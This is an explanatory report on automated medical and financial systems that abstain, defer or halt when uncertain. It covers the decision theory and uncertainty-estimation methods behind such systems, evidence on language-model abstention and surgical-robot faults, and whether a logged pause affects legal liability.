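# Automated systems that stop or hand over when unsure, in medicine and finance: does stopping protect anyone from liability?

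## What does it mean for an automated system to stop when unsure, and why might that matter in law?

Some automated systems make a decision only when their estimated confidence in it is high enough. Below that level they stop or pass the decision to a person. Software that reads medical scans or issues prescriptions can work this way, as can surgical robots and share-trading programs. Engineers have studied the design since at least 1970, under names such as "reject option", "selective prediction" and "learning to defer". If a machine makes most of its mistakes on cases where its confidence is low, giving those cases to someone else should prevent many of the mistakes.

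The design matters in law because stopping can also hurt people. A patient can bleed while a surgeon takes over from a robot, and an investor can lose money while a trading program is stopped. The maker of the machine, the hospital or bank that used it, or the person who took over may then have to pay. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a deliberate, recorded stop should help any of them in court.

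### Three ways to stop

Abstaining means giving no decision on a case. Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays receives a badly blurred one. The program reports nothing, and the X-ray goes to a radiologist, who reads it as radiologists did before the program existed.

Deferring means passing a case to a person or another system instead of deciding it. For example, if a patient requests a drug that might interact with one they already take, a prescribing program might send the request and its reason for deferring to a doctor, who decides.

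Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, distinguishes abstention from deferral by what happens to the case next. In most research on abstention, the machine does not answer, and that is the end of the analysis. In research on deferral, the designer usually models the expert who receives the case, including how often that expert is wrong. A system that abstains can appear to perform very well because nobody has counted what happened to the cases it left unanswered.

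Halting means stopping an action already under way. For example, a surgical robot might stop partway through stitching a blood vessel because its camera no longer shows the needle. A half-stitched vessel can't wait the way an X-ray or a prescription usually can, so the designer has to plan the fallback state, which is the condition the system leaves the patient in when it stops. The designer also has to plan the handover, including when a person takes control and what information that person receives. Halting a trading program raises the same problem, because its owner still holds whatever it has bought and prices keep moving.

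In all of these cases someone must choose a confidence threshold, the level of estimated certainty below which the system stops. Raising the threshold lowers the system's coverage, the share of cases it decides itself. If the threshold is high enough, the system makes no mistakes because it decides no cases.

### What a stop costs

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 where the threshold should go. Chow's rule compares two losses. If the machine acts, its expected loss is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of being wrong. If it defers, the loss is whatever deferring costs. The machine should therefore act only when

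probability of error × cost of an error < cost of deferring.

The break-even point is the loss from deferring divided by the loss from an error. In this illustration, an error causes a loss of 100 units in both a radiologists' reading room and an operating theatre, though only the ratios between the figures matter.

| | Reading room | Mid-operation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that the human errs | 2% | 10% |
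| Expected cost of human error | 2 | 10 |
| Total cost of deferring | 4 | 30 |
| Defer when the machine's chance of error exceeds | 4% | 30% |

If both machines have a 10% chance of being wrong, acting has an expected harm of 10 in either setting. Deferring in the reading room has an expected harm of 4, so the scan should go to the radiologist. Stopping in the theatre can itself cause harm, with an expected value of 30, so the robot should carry on. An engineer who used the reading-room threshold in the theatre because it seemed cautious would triple the expected harm at that moment.

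The threshold for handing over falls if surgical errors are much worse than this. The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES, 2025) observes in a white paper on liability that AI-guided decisions in surgery may have irreversible outcomes. Suppose an error does 300 units of harm. The surgeon's 10% error rate now adds an expected 30 units, the delay still adds 20, and the threshold falls from 30% to about 17%. It keeps falling as errors get worse, but it never goes below 10%, the surgeon's own error rate, because below that point the surgeon is more likely than the system to make the error.

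The harm from deferring, relative to the harm from an error, also varies from one moment to the next. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule that allows for this. An error carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer carries none, and deferring in case x carries a penalty of c(x). The machine should defer whenever the probability of its best answer is no higher than 1 − c(x). That makes the confidence threshold 96% in the reading room and 70% in the theatre. The same robot might need a very different threshold once an artery is open than it did before the first incision.

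In some situations, stopping is never right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, says the penalty for deferring must be higher than for a correct answer and lower than for an error. With only two possible answers, it must be less than half the penalty for an error, because a random guess is wrong half the time. If heavy bleeding pushed the penalty for stopping above 50 in the theatre example, a robot with two options should pick the more likely one and keep going, however unsure it was.

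*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a machine can apply this rule without calculating its exact chance of being right, as long as it can determine whether that chance is above or below the threshold. If deferring is a fifth as bad as making an error, the threshold is 80%, so the machine would answer whether its confidence was 88% or 96%.

The system must still place each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* cautions that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as in practice they nearly always are. Doku proves that raising the threshold reliably improves accuracy on the cases a system keeps only if the system was no more accurate on the cases it gives up than on those that remain. On film ratings that had drifted over time, Doku found that a confidence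 score based on the number of past observations failed this condition as often as abstaining at random did.

### The legal vocabulary

A person is liable in negligence when they owe someone a duty to take care, fail to take it, and cause harm by that failure. The injured person normally has to prove all of this. The standard of care is the level of care that a reasonably competent person or firm would take in the circumstances. Courts therefore judge a radiologist against other competent radiologists and do not require perfection.

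This standard has something in common with Chow's rule. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. When the precaution is deferring a decision, this is the same comparison as in Chow's rule. Courts rarely calculate it with real numbers, but it suggests why a stop does not prove care by itself, because on Hand's test a reasonable firm need not take a precaution whose burden is greater than the expected harm it prevents.

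A product defect is a fault in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. The maker can be liable for it, in many places without proof of carelessness. A surgical robot that halts needlessly because of one bad sensor has a manufacturing fault. If every robot of that model halts too readily, or never halts at all, the design may be at fault. If the manual doesn't tell surgeons what the arm does after a halt, the warnings are at fault.

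In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes extending part of this approach to negligence. Products liability already has a "malfunction doctrine", and Ramakrishnan wants a similar one for foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind many current products. If such a model clearly defeated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the injured person's case would reach the jury without further proof. This would be hard to apply to a sudden halt, because the maker would argue that what the patient calls a malfunction was the safety feature working as intended.

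A safe harbour is a legal rule that removes or limits liability for conduct that meets stated conditions. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, argues that safe harbours can hurt people whose conduct falls outside them, because others may treat that conduct as illegal even though the rule does not say it is. For example, if a law protected the makers of machines that record every pause, a hospital's lawyers might refuse to let it buy any other kind, even a safer one.

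Engineers sometimes use "safe harbor" to mean a fallback state, as in *No Log = No Action*, a technical specification for a scheme called Ternary Logic. In that state, a moving machine slows under control to a stable rest, and a trading system stops transacting and preserves its cash. Reaching this state does not give anyone immunity from a lawsuit.

### The dispute

One side holds, with some justification, that a recorded pause shows care and that the law should protect those who build it in. After an accident involving an automated system, the injured person and the court can struggle to find out why the system acted as it did. A log made at the time, showing that the system was unsure, stopped and called for help, explains much of this. Such a log also costs money to build. If it doesn't help a firm in court, and every stop creates another occasion for a lawsuit, firms have a reason to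 build systems that continue even when unsure.

In *Ternary Moral Logic*, Lev Goukassian proposes an elaborate version of this view, in which an AI system has three states: +1 to proceed, −1 to refuse, and 0 for a pause named "Sacred Zero". The system must log each decision before it acts, and cryptographic seals expose later tampering. Ternary Logic is the financial counterpart, which Goukassian (2026) presents in *Constitutional Silicon* as a peer-reviewed framework from the journal *AI and Ethics*. One of the framework's supporting documents, *Ternary Logic as Constitutional Substrate*, cites the 2010 flash crash as an argument for pausing.

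Goukassian's proposal treats a documented pause as evidence of "duty of care" and the lack of one as grounds to presume negligence. The firm would then have to prove that it acted properly, whereas normally the victim would have to prove that it did not. This is the harm to outsiders that Morse describes, except that here it is the stated aim. However, only a court or a legislature can create such a presumption, not a technical framework.

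The proposal is also unsettled on points that would matter a good deal at trial. One passage of *Ternary Moral Logic* says the pause only records the hesitation, "never halting execution", while another says the system halts until a human authorises it to resume. A record of doubt on which nobody acted is poor evidence of care and would help the victim's case. Goukassian's *Ternary Logic (TL)* would let a firm with a missing log rebut the presumption, but *Ternary Moral Logic* would not. *Ternary Logic as Constitutional Substrate* caps pauses in high-frequency trading at 50 milliseconds, which leaves time for another automated check but not for a person to intervene.

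The idea behind the three-state gate is older than its vocabulary. For financial decisions, *No Log = No Action* has the system execute at 99% confidence or above, reject at 1% or below, and hold in between. This is Chow's rule for a two-way choice, with the cost of deferring fixed at one hundredth of the cost of an error. That ratio may suit a bank transfer that can wait until tomorrow. In an operating theatre with the costs given earlier, the same gate would stop the robot at a 2% chance of error, when carrying on has an expected cost of 2 and stopping costs 30. Elsewhere, Goukassian describes thresholds that adjust to conditions, which is closer to what Chow's rule requires.

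The other side of the dispute holds that a pause moves harm and blame to whoever takes over. The theatre figures show how this could happen. In 1,000 hypothetical moments in surgery when the robot has a 10% chance of being wrong, it would make about 100 errors if it always carried on, at a total cost of 10,000. If it always stopped, the surgeons who took over would also make about 100 errors, and the delays would add 20,000, bringing the total to 30,000. The robot's record would show no errors because they would all be attributed to surgeons, and its log would be proof that it had stopped before they occurred.

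Ordinary intuition may well favour the maker of a robot that stops partway through surgery. *The Price of Autonomy*, an article on liability for medical robots and software, starts with a surgeon whose hand slips with a scalpel and cuts a vital tendon. Most people would hold the surgeon primarily responsible. The article supports a mixed regime, with negligence for robots that complement a professional and strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, for automation that replaces one. A robot that halts partway is hard to place in that scheme because it does the surgeon's work until it stops, and then the surgeon works alone on whatever it has left behind.

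Defenders of pausing can respond with an example from radiology. If a machine hands radiologists 1,000 scans, each of which it has a 10% chance of misreading, they make about 20 errors, whereas the machine would have made about 100. The total cost falls from 10,000 to 4,000, and patients are clearly better off. But the radiologists must answer for those 20 errors, and they would have had none to answer for if the machine had read the scans itself.

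## Can a machine tell when it is unsure?

Chow's rule requires the probability that the machine is wrong, which the machine usually has to estimate itself. Its estimates are often good enough to be useful on cases that resemble its training data. They are much less reliable when conditions have changed, and may then give no sign that anything is wrong.

### Confidence from the output

Most classifiers give each possible answer a raw score and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two possible answers, a standard conversion is 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the raw score. A score of 0 becomes 50% and a score of 2 becomes about 88%. A system with a confidence threshold of 85% would defer the first case and act on the second.

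The 88% means little until somebody compares it with results. A well-calibrated system's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 88% of the answers it gives at 88% confidence should be right. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, a study of medical image models, point out that calibration is a property of a group of predictions, because any single prediction is either right or wrong. An overconfident system lets errors through with too little scrutiny, and an underconfident one sends people cases that it could have handled.

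To measure calibration, engineers sort predictions into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, is the expected calibration error. Suppose half of a system's answers have 90% confidence and 80% of them are right, while the other half have 70% confidence and 70% of them are right. The expected calibration error is 5 percentage points.

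A common fix is temperature scaling, which *Calibrated Abstention for Reliable TCR–pMHC Binding Prediction under Epitope Shift* (2026) applies to predictions about the immune system. Engineers divide every raw score by a single number, T. They choose the T that makes the new probabilities best fit a set of cases with known answers. If T is 2, a raw score of 2 becomes 1 and the confidence falls from 88% to 73%.

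When there are only two possible answers, this repair never changes how the cases rank by confidence, so a system that is most confident about the cases it gets wrong will remain so. Good calibration is also not enough for good deferral. A system that gives every case 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it has no way to choose which cases to defer.

Language models write answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probabilities they calculate are for the next token, which is not the same as the probability of a diagnosis. Tang and Chen built a medical model that gives a probability to each item on a list of candidate answers, and compared it with a text-writing version of the same model trained on the same images. In three of four kinds of task, the list-based version had a mismatch between confidence and accuracy that was 9 to 126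 times smaller, with similar accuracy. The text-writing version did better at the fourth task, counting. The list-based version also learned from more labels per image, so the change of format may not explain the whole improvement.

### Disagreement between models

Engineers can also train several copies of a model from different random starting points and check whether their outputs agree. Suppose ten copies process the same scan. Their average estimate of the chance of disease is 50% if every copy gives 50%, or if five give 95% and five give 5%. The average doesn't show that the copies disagree sharply in the second case.

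When all the copies give a probability of 50%, the case itself is probably ambiguous, perhaps because the scan is blurred. More training data of the same kind wouldn't remove this uncertainty, which is called aleatoric. When the copies give conflicting answers, the model more likely had too little relevant training data, perhaps because it included few patients like this one. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data could reduce it.

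If a model is unsure because a scan is blurred, a second scan might help more than a radiologist, who would see the same blur. If it is unsure because its training data included too few similar patients, a radiologist who has seen many could help a great deal. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, applies a similar distinction to share trading. A trading system should take smaller positions if the market is noisy, but abstain if its model doesn't fit current conditions.

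Sanderink cites a 2024 finding by Mucsányi and colleagues that methods rarely separate the two kinds cleanly, especially when the inputs have changed. Copies of a model can also make the same mistake. If all ten were trained on images from one hospital's scanner, they may all give the same wrong answer for an image from another scanner.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose a hospital wants a 90% guarantee and has 99 past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, use a version of the method that would work like this:

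1. For each past case, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high result means the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. In general, for n cases and an allowed miss rate of ε, the position is (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. Suppose the cutoff is 0.7.
3. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis whose result is 0.7 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

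If the model gives a patient a 55% chance of pneumonia, 35% of heart failure and 10% of a blood clot, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. A designer could have the system defer whenever the set contains more than one diagnosis. For a patient with a 92% chance of pneumonia, the set would contain only pneumonia, so the system would act.

Over many patients, the set will contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger sets. Engineers call this a coverage guarantee, but "coverage" here does not mean the share of cases the system decides itself.

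The guarantee applies to all patients together, not specifically to those on whom the system acts. Among 1,000 patients, the sets may miss the right diagnosis 100 times. If the system decides only the 400 cases where the set contains a single diagnosis, and all 100 misses fall among them, it is wrong in a quarter of the cases it decides.

It also rests on an assumption called exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, so the new patient could just as well have been one of the 99. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) calls this assumption "routinely violated" when cases depend on earlier ones or conditions shift. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) shows the effect in a test where the average changes abruptly. The ranges from several methods with a 90% target contained the right value only 81%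 to 84% of the time, because their cutoffs came from data before the change. Methods that adapt did better, including one that widens its ranges after misses. Such a method can adjust only once the right value is known, which can take a long time in medicine.

### Learning when to defer

The methods above estimate only whether the machine will be wrong. Learned deferral can also take into account whether the person who receives the case will do any better. Suppose a machine has a 70% chance of being right about one patient, and doctors are right about such patients 60% of the time. For another patient, the figures are 90% for the machine and 97% for doctors. Leaving aside the effects of delay, the machine should keep the first case and defer the second. A machine that deferred whenever its confidence fell below 80% would do the opposite. To learn when to defer, the system needs records of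 how doctors performed on similar cases, including their mistakes.

Simpler versions of learned deferral treat "defer" as one more answer, with a fixed penalty. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two of these with five methods that defer when an uncertainty estimate is too high. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed the disease. If a system defers the right images, its accuracy on the rest should rise as it defers more.

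Both learned systems did this at first. One began to deteriorate when it deferred about 15% of images, and the other at about 40%. One of them had learned to defer mostly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Such a system is not detecting its own mistakes, although a clinic might still like it because it sends most glaucoma patients to a doctor.

Three of the five uncertainty methods improved steadily as they deferred more. They included the simplest, which uses the model's output probability, and SWAG, which samples slightly different versions of one trained network and measures how much they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each pass, got worse the more it deferred. The methods were also overconfident, and a small change in the threshold sometimes made a system defer every image.

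Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or noise to the images. Blur had little effect, but with noise, only SWAG and one other uncertainty method still behaved as expected, and one of the learned systems consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly. On photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, every system classified so badly that the researchers saw no point in studying deferral.

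This is decent evidence that uncertainty estimates work better than the simpler kind of learned deferral, though it comes from one collection of images. It applies less to systems that learn from doctors' actual performance, because neither of the learned systems used records of that performance.

### When conditions change

The new camera is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it now receives. Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases and acts on the 8,000 for which its confidence is at least 95%. If it is calibrated, it should make at most about 400 errors. Then the hospital replaces its scanner, and accuracy on these cases falls to 88%, which means 960 errors, while the confidence scores stay the same. Because the threshold applies to the confidence score, the system still defers only the other 2,000 cases, and its log still records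 8,000 decisions made with at least 95% confidence.

Staff could catch the problem by checking results, but only once someone knows the right answers. In a random sample of 200 of those decisions, they should find about 10 errors if accuracy is 95% and about 24 if it is 88%, a difference large enough to notice.

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) illustrates the difficulty using credit-risk models tested on data from a later period. Their calibration error was 7.1 to 8.1 percentage points. Recalibration reduced the error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points, but it used outcomes from the later period, which a lender would not have had when making the decisions.

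Doku found that abstaining improved accuracy almost steadily when the uncertainty came from missing data, for example when a system had few past observations of a user. Uncertainty from changes over time was harder to detect. On the film ratings, abstaining based on the number of past observations had worked no better than abstaining at random, but signals such as disagreement between models and the age of the data did better. With these signals, raising the threshold lowered accuracy once or twice instead of three times.

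Financial markets change often, and the outcome of a forecast is usually known soon enough to test a system's confidence. Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, studied forecasts of the daily loss that a US share index should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 1,751 trading days between 2018 and 2024, the index's losses exceeded the forecasts of three standard models on 1.83%, 1.94% and 4.05% of days.

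Conformal methods brought most of these averages close to 1%, but some did worse on volatile days. With the forecasting model that adapted most slowly, three methods that adjust their limits based on past misses still had losses above those limits on 1.71% to 2.29% of days in the most volatile fifth of the period. They widened their limits only after a run of misses. Schmitt's own method, which gives more weight to past days with similar volatility, reduced the figure to 0.86% by setting higher loss limits on average. Higher limits could require a bank to hold more capital.

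Sanderink tested whether uncertainty estimates can show that a whole trading strategy has stopped working. The simulation covered up to 100 AI-related US shares from February 2016 to February 2025. One model ranked the shares by expected return, and a second predicted how wrong each ranking would be. The second model had some success with individual shares, but when Sanderink combined its estimates to identify bad days for the strategy, they scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

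Sanderink also proves that such estimates cannot reliably detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome if the inputs themselves look exactly as they did before. For example, shares with a certain pattern might once have risen but now fall. Any score that a fixed model calculates from the inputs alone will look the same as before, so no combination of those scores can detect the change better than chance. The results of an experiment on images were consistent with this. Combined uncertainty estimates scored 0.955 when the images were corrupted, and exactly 0.5 when the images stayed the same and only the correct labels changed.

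Comparing earlier rankings with the shares' actual performance worked better. This scored 0.72 over the full period, against 0.45 for a rule based on expected market volatility. However, a version of the strategy that stopped when recent results were poor, and also limited its riskier positions, had a lower return for the risk it took (a Sharpe ratio of 1.88, down from 2.73). Its worst loss during crises improved only from 7.4% to 6.7%. These results come from simulations on a narrow group of shares, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of shares.

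### Language models and missing information

A language model can abstain by choosing an option such as "I don't know". Machcha and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice medical questions. They used another model to delete an important fact from each question and added an option to abstain.

Human annotators reviewed 49 of the altered questions and judged that abstaining was right for 38 of them. Models from the Qwen family abstained on seven, and the annotators agreed with five of those, so precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, was 71.43%. The models answered the other 33 questions on which they should have abstained, so recall, the share of justified abstentions that they made, was only 13.16%. Seven abstentions are too few to say much about precision, but recall this low is unlikely to be due to chance.

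Results varied widely between models. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o never abstained, even when a key fact was missing. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 71% of the incomplete questions, but also on 60% of the complete ones. Its accuracy on complete questions fell from 53% to 27% when it was given the option to abstain. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model can detect missing information.

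In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested the newer models Qwen 3.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave each model 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence about 50 synthetic patients, making 200 situations. They did not tell the models how much evidence was hidden. In each situation, a model could make a diagnosis, request one more fact or defer to a clinician.

At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with all the evidence available, they disagreed in 37 of 50. Qwen asked for another fact in half the situations where there was nothing left to reveal, while Gemini usually made a diagnosis. A hospital that switched from one model to the other would have a very different deferral policy, even with the same instructions.

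Yang and Wu also tested whether the options to ask and defer helped Qwen. When it could only decide or abstain, Qwen made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. With both options added, it avoided 14 of the 32 errors but lost 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses. It also made new errors in other situations, so total errors fell only from 32 to 30.

Asking for information had a similar problem. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time after seeing a fact it had chosen, compared with 57% after a randomly chosen fact, though this difference may be due to chance. Its diagnoses were no more accurate after a chosen fact (65%) than after a random one (67%). The study can't show which action was best in each situation because the dataset contains only the correct diagnoses.

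### Unequal effects

A system can improve on average while treating some groups worse. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that predictive uncertainty tends to be concentrated in groups under-represented in the data. Abstention can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups, and even reduce accuracy for groups that already had the worst results.

Deferring uncertain cases can reduce a system's accuracy on the cases it keeps. Suppose a system would be right about 70 of 100 patients from a small group. It defers 40 of them, including 32 it would have got right. It is then right about only 38 of the remaining 60, so its accuracy for the group falls from 70% to 63%. Confidence scores that work well for most patients may still rank this group's cases badly, and a test on all patients together could easily miss the problem.

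*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) measured a gap of this kind in income predictions. When the system abstained based on uncertainty, the rate of false negatives (people with high incomes whom it put in the low-income group) differed by as much as 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. A method that also rejected predictions at high risk of unfairness reduced the largest gap between groups to 20 points.

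Whether deferral helps or harms people depends on who takes over their cases and how quickly they deal with them. If a doctor is more accurate than the machine for an under-represented group, its members may benefit from seeing the doctor more often. But they may also wait longer, and the doctor may be biased too.

Institutions could also abuse the design. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", using uncertainty estimates as an excuse to defer people an institution would rather not serve. A lender could set a threshold that sends most applicants from one neighbourhood to a slow manual review, and its records would show only that the system was unsure about them.

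## What happens to the patient when a surgical robot stops?

The surgical robots now in hospitals stop because of equipment faults, not low confidence. On the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, a surgeon at a console controls the camera and instruments throughout the operation (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). Most commercial surgical robots are at Level 0, meaning no autonomy, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*. Robots at this level make no decisions, so they have no confidence threshold that could trigger a stop. Their faults still show how a sudden stop can affect an operation and what the surgical team must do next.

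### How today's robots stop

When a da Vinci has a recoverable fault, a light on the affected arm turns yellow and an alarm sounds. Staff follow the instructions on the screen and the operation continues. When the fault is non-recoverable, the light turns red, and staff must note the error number and restart the whole system. If restarting doesn't fix the fault, *Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)* advises removing the robot and converting to another method, such as laparoscopy (keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments) or open surgery through a larger incision. The surgeon can also abandon the operation and reschedule it.

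Intuitive Surgical's *da Vinci Si* (2014), a draft manual for an older model, requires staff to take every instrument out of the patient before restarting the robot, although the camera can stay in. If a failed instrument is gripping tissue, someone has to open its jaws by hand with a special tool. If an instrument can't safely come out, staff must watch its arm closely during the restart in case it moves. The surgeon's console shows no picture until the system is running again.

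The robot also has an emergency stop button, which ends robotic control and leaves the instruments and camera where they are. Closed jaws stay closed, though they may grip less firmly.

A faulty sensor can also stop an arm that is otherwise working. Intuitive Surgical's *Faults on the da Vinci Xi Surgical System Patient Cart Arms* (2015) warned hospitals about a bad batch of position sensors. Each joint has a main sensor and a second one to check it, and the arm stops if their readings disagree. The checking sensors in this batch were failing early. Intuitive said the fault leaves the system in a "safe state", but if the fault persisted, the surgeon had to continue with three arms, abandon the operation or convert. Intuitive knew of no injuries. It acknowledged that converting might put the patient at higher risk, because open surgery has historically had more complications. A conversion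 can also lead to a lawsuit, as it did in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*.

The people who take over may not know what has gone wrong. In an operation described in *A roadmap for robotic-assisted sigmoid resection in diverticular disease*, a Senhance robot displayed the errors "limited motion" and "exceeding force" although nothing looked wrong with its arms. The surgeons switched to laparoscopy, and technicians later found a damaged arm.

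Surgeons can also respond badly to a stop. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, describe a chest operation in which an electronic part failed and caused a non-recoverable error. Instead of converting, the surgeon carried on by operating the camera by hand. The operation became very long, the patient's body cavity lost the gas holding it open, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the injury to a combination of causes, including the fault and poor training and troubleshooting procedures.

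Better instructions might prevent some of this. *Robotic Malfunction Checklist* (Desir, Gopal and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 31 surgeons and surgical trainees had to fix a series of simulated da Vinci errors. One group had a checklist based on service records and operating-room recordings, and the other used its normal methods. The checklist group resolved the third error 43% faster and reported a lower workload on most measures. This is good evidence that a checklist speeds up recovery from known faults. The trial didn't measure harm to patients, and a checklist of common faults may not help much when a robot stops because the anatomy is unfamiliar.

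### How often operations are interrupted

The largest count for a single year is an analysis by Marco Paciotti, a doctor in Milan, summarised in *AUA 2025* (Pham, 2025). It covered all 1,835,192 procedures performed worldwide with the da Vinci X and Xi in 2022. About 45,000 of them (2.45%) had at least one system message. Surgeons abandoned 0.07% of all procedures and converted 0.05% to surgery without the robot. Even if all of these followed a system message, surgeons still used the robot to finish about 19 in 20 of the procedures that had one. The data came from Intuitive, which can count the messages its robots generate automatically but has an interest in the result.

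*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) used reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from January 2015 to June 2025. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 published studies, and its conversion rate includes only conversions caused by malfunctions.

| Source | Procedures | Converted, per 100,000 | Abandoned, per 100,000 |
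|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's records (Pham) | 1.8 million | 50 | 70 |
| Reports to the FDA (Hsieh and Huang) | 15.9 million | 21.8 | 2.1 |
| Pooled studies (Paciotti and colleagues) | 3.3 million | 90 | not given |

The rate of abandoned operations is about 33 times higher in the manufacturer's records than in the FDA reports. Under-reporting probably explains much of the difference. Using FDA reports from 2000 to 2013, Alemzadeh and colleagues found malfunctions in 0.46% of procedures, while hospitals that published their own figures averaged 3%. If a robot fails and the patient goes home unharmed to wait for a new surgery date, the hospital may not report it.

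The rates also have different denominators. Hsieh and Huang's 15.9 million procedures average 1.5 million a year, which looks like worldwide use. An American database probably misses many events in other countries, so dividing its count by worldwide procedures would make the rates too low. The sources may also define an abandoned operation differently. For example, an operation that staff cancel because the robot fails its start-up checks might count in one database but not another.

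Different robots and operations add to the variation. In Hsieh and Huang's data, the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, had 9.4 times the conversion rate of the X and Xi. Alemzadeh and colleagues found about three times as many conversions per procedure in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Errors can also be more common when a robot is new. *Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy Performed with the Novel Surgical Robotic Platform Hugo RAS* covers one hospital's first 132 prostate removals with the Hugo robot. Staff recorded 17 errors, eight of them in the first nine operations.

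The manufacturer's rate of abandoned operations is probably more accurate than the rate from FDA reports. By any of these figures, faults seldom end robotic operations, and injuries are even rarer. Paciotti and colleagues put injuries from malfunctions at 0.01% of procedures. In *Comparison of short-term surgical outcomes using da Vinci S, Si and Xi*, a study of stomach cancer surgery, surgeons switched to another surgical method in two operations because of robot malfunctions, and neither patient had complications.

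Some stops hurt patients. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 536 reports of system errors, in which the robot's safety checks had detected a problem. Surgeons switched to non-robotic surgery in 62% of these operations and rescheduled 25%, and staff restarted the system in 43%, with some operations counted more than once. The people who filed the reports classed 23 of the events as injuries and one as a death. These figures don't show how risky the average stop is, because people are more likely to report serious ones.

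### What faults can teach about low confidence

These rates would be a poor guide to a robot that halts when unsure. A worn sensor can fail at any point in an operation, but a robot is more likely to be unsure when the anatomy is unusual or blood covers the camera, which are bad times for a handover. Today's surgeon is also already at the controls when a fault occurs. A surgeon who has only been watching may have come to trust the robot too much (automation bias) and may need time to work out what the robot was doing.

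In one respect, though, a low-confidence halt should be easier to handle than a fault. The robot still works, so the surgeon could take over the same instruments through the same console without a restart or a conversion. The fault records are most useful for showing what happens when the surgeon can't use the robot either. They also show that a team needs to plan and practice the handover, whatever caused it.

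### Robots that act by themselves

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known recent experiment, in which a system of the same name was tested on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. Running on a da Vinci robot, the system carried out the 17-step part of gallbladder removal in which a surgeon clips and cuts the artery and the bile duct. It completed every step on all eight organs without anyone taking over, although it paused for staff to load clips and change tools.

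SRT-H has one model that chooses what to do next and another that moves the arms. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planning model processes recent camera images every three seconds and turns a correction flag on or off. The arms continue with the current step unless the flag is on, in which case they follow a corrective instruction, such as moving the left gripper closer to the camera. To teach the system to recover, the researchers put the robot in bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how a person got out of them. The flag was right 95% of the time, and the corrective instruction, chosen from 18 possible movements, was right 70% of the time.

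The flag only determines whether the robot continues or corrects itself, and neither option calls a person. It was the supervising surgeon's job to stop the robot. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran the robot quite slowly so that they could intervene. SRT-H therefore shows that a robot can fix small mistakes without halting, but not that it can recognise a problem it can't fix.

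Eight successes are also a small sample. If the robot's true failure rate were 31%, it would still succeed eight times in a row about one time in 20. High reliability is harder to achieve in long operations, because a robot that gets each of 17 steps right 99% of the time will complete all of them only 84% of the time. Organs outside the body also don't bleed or move with breathing.

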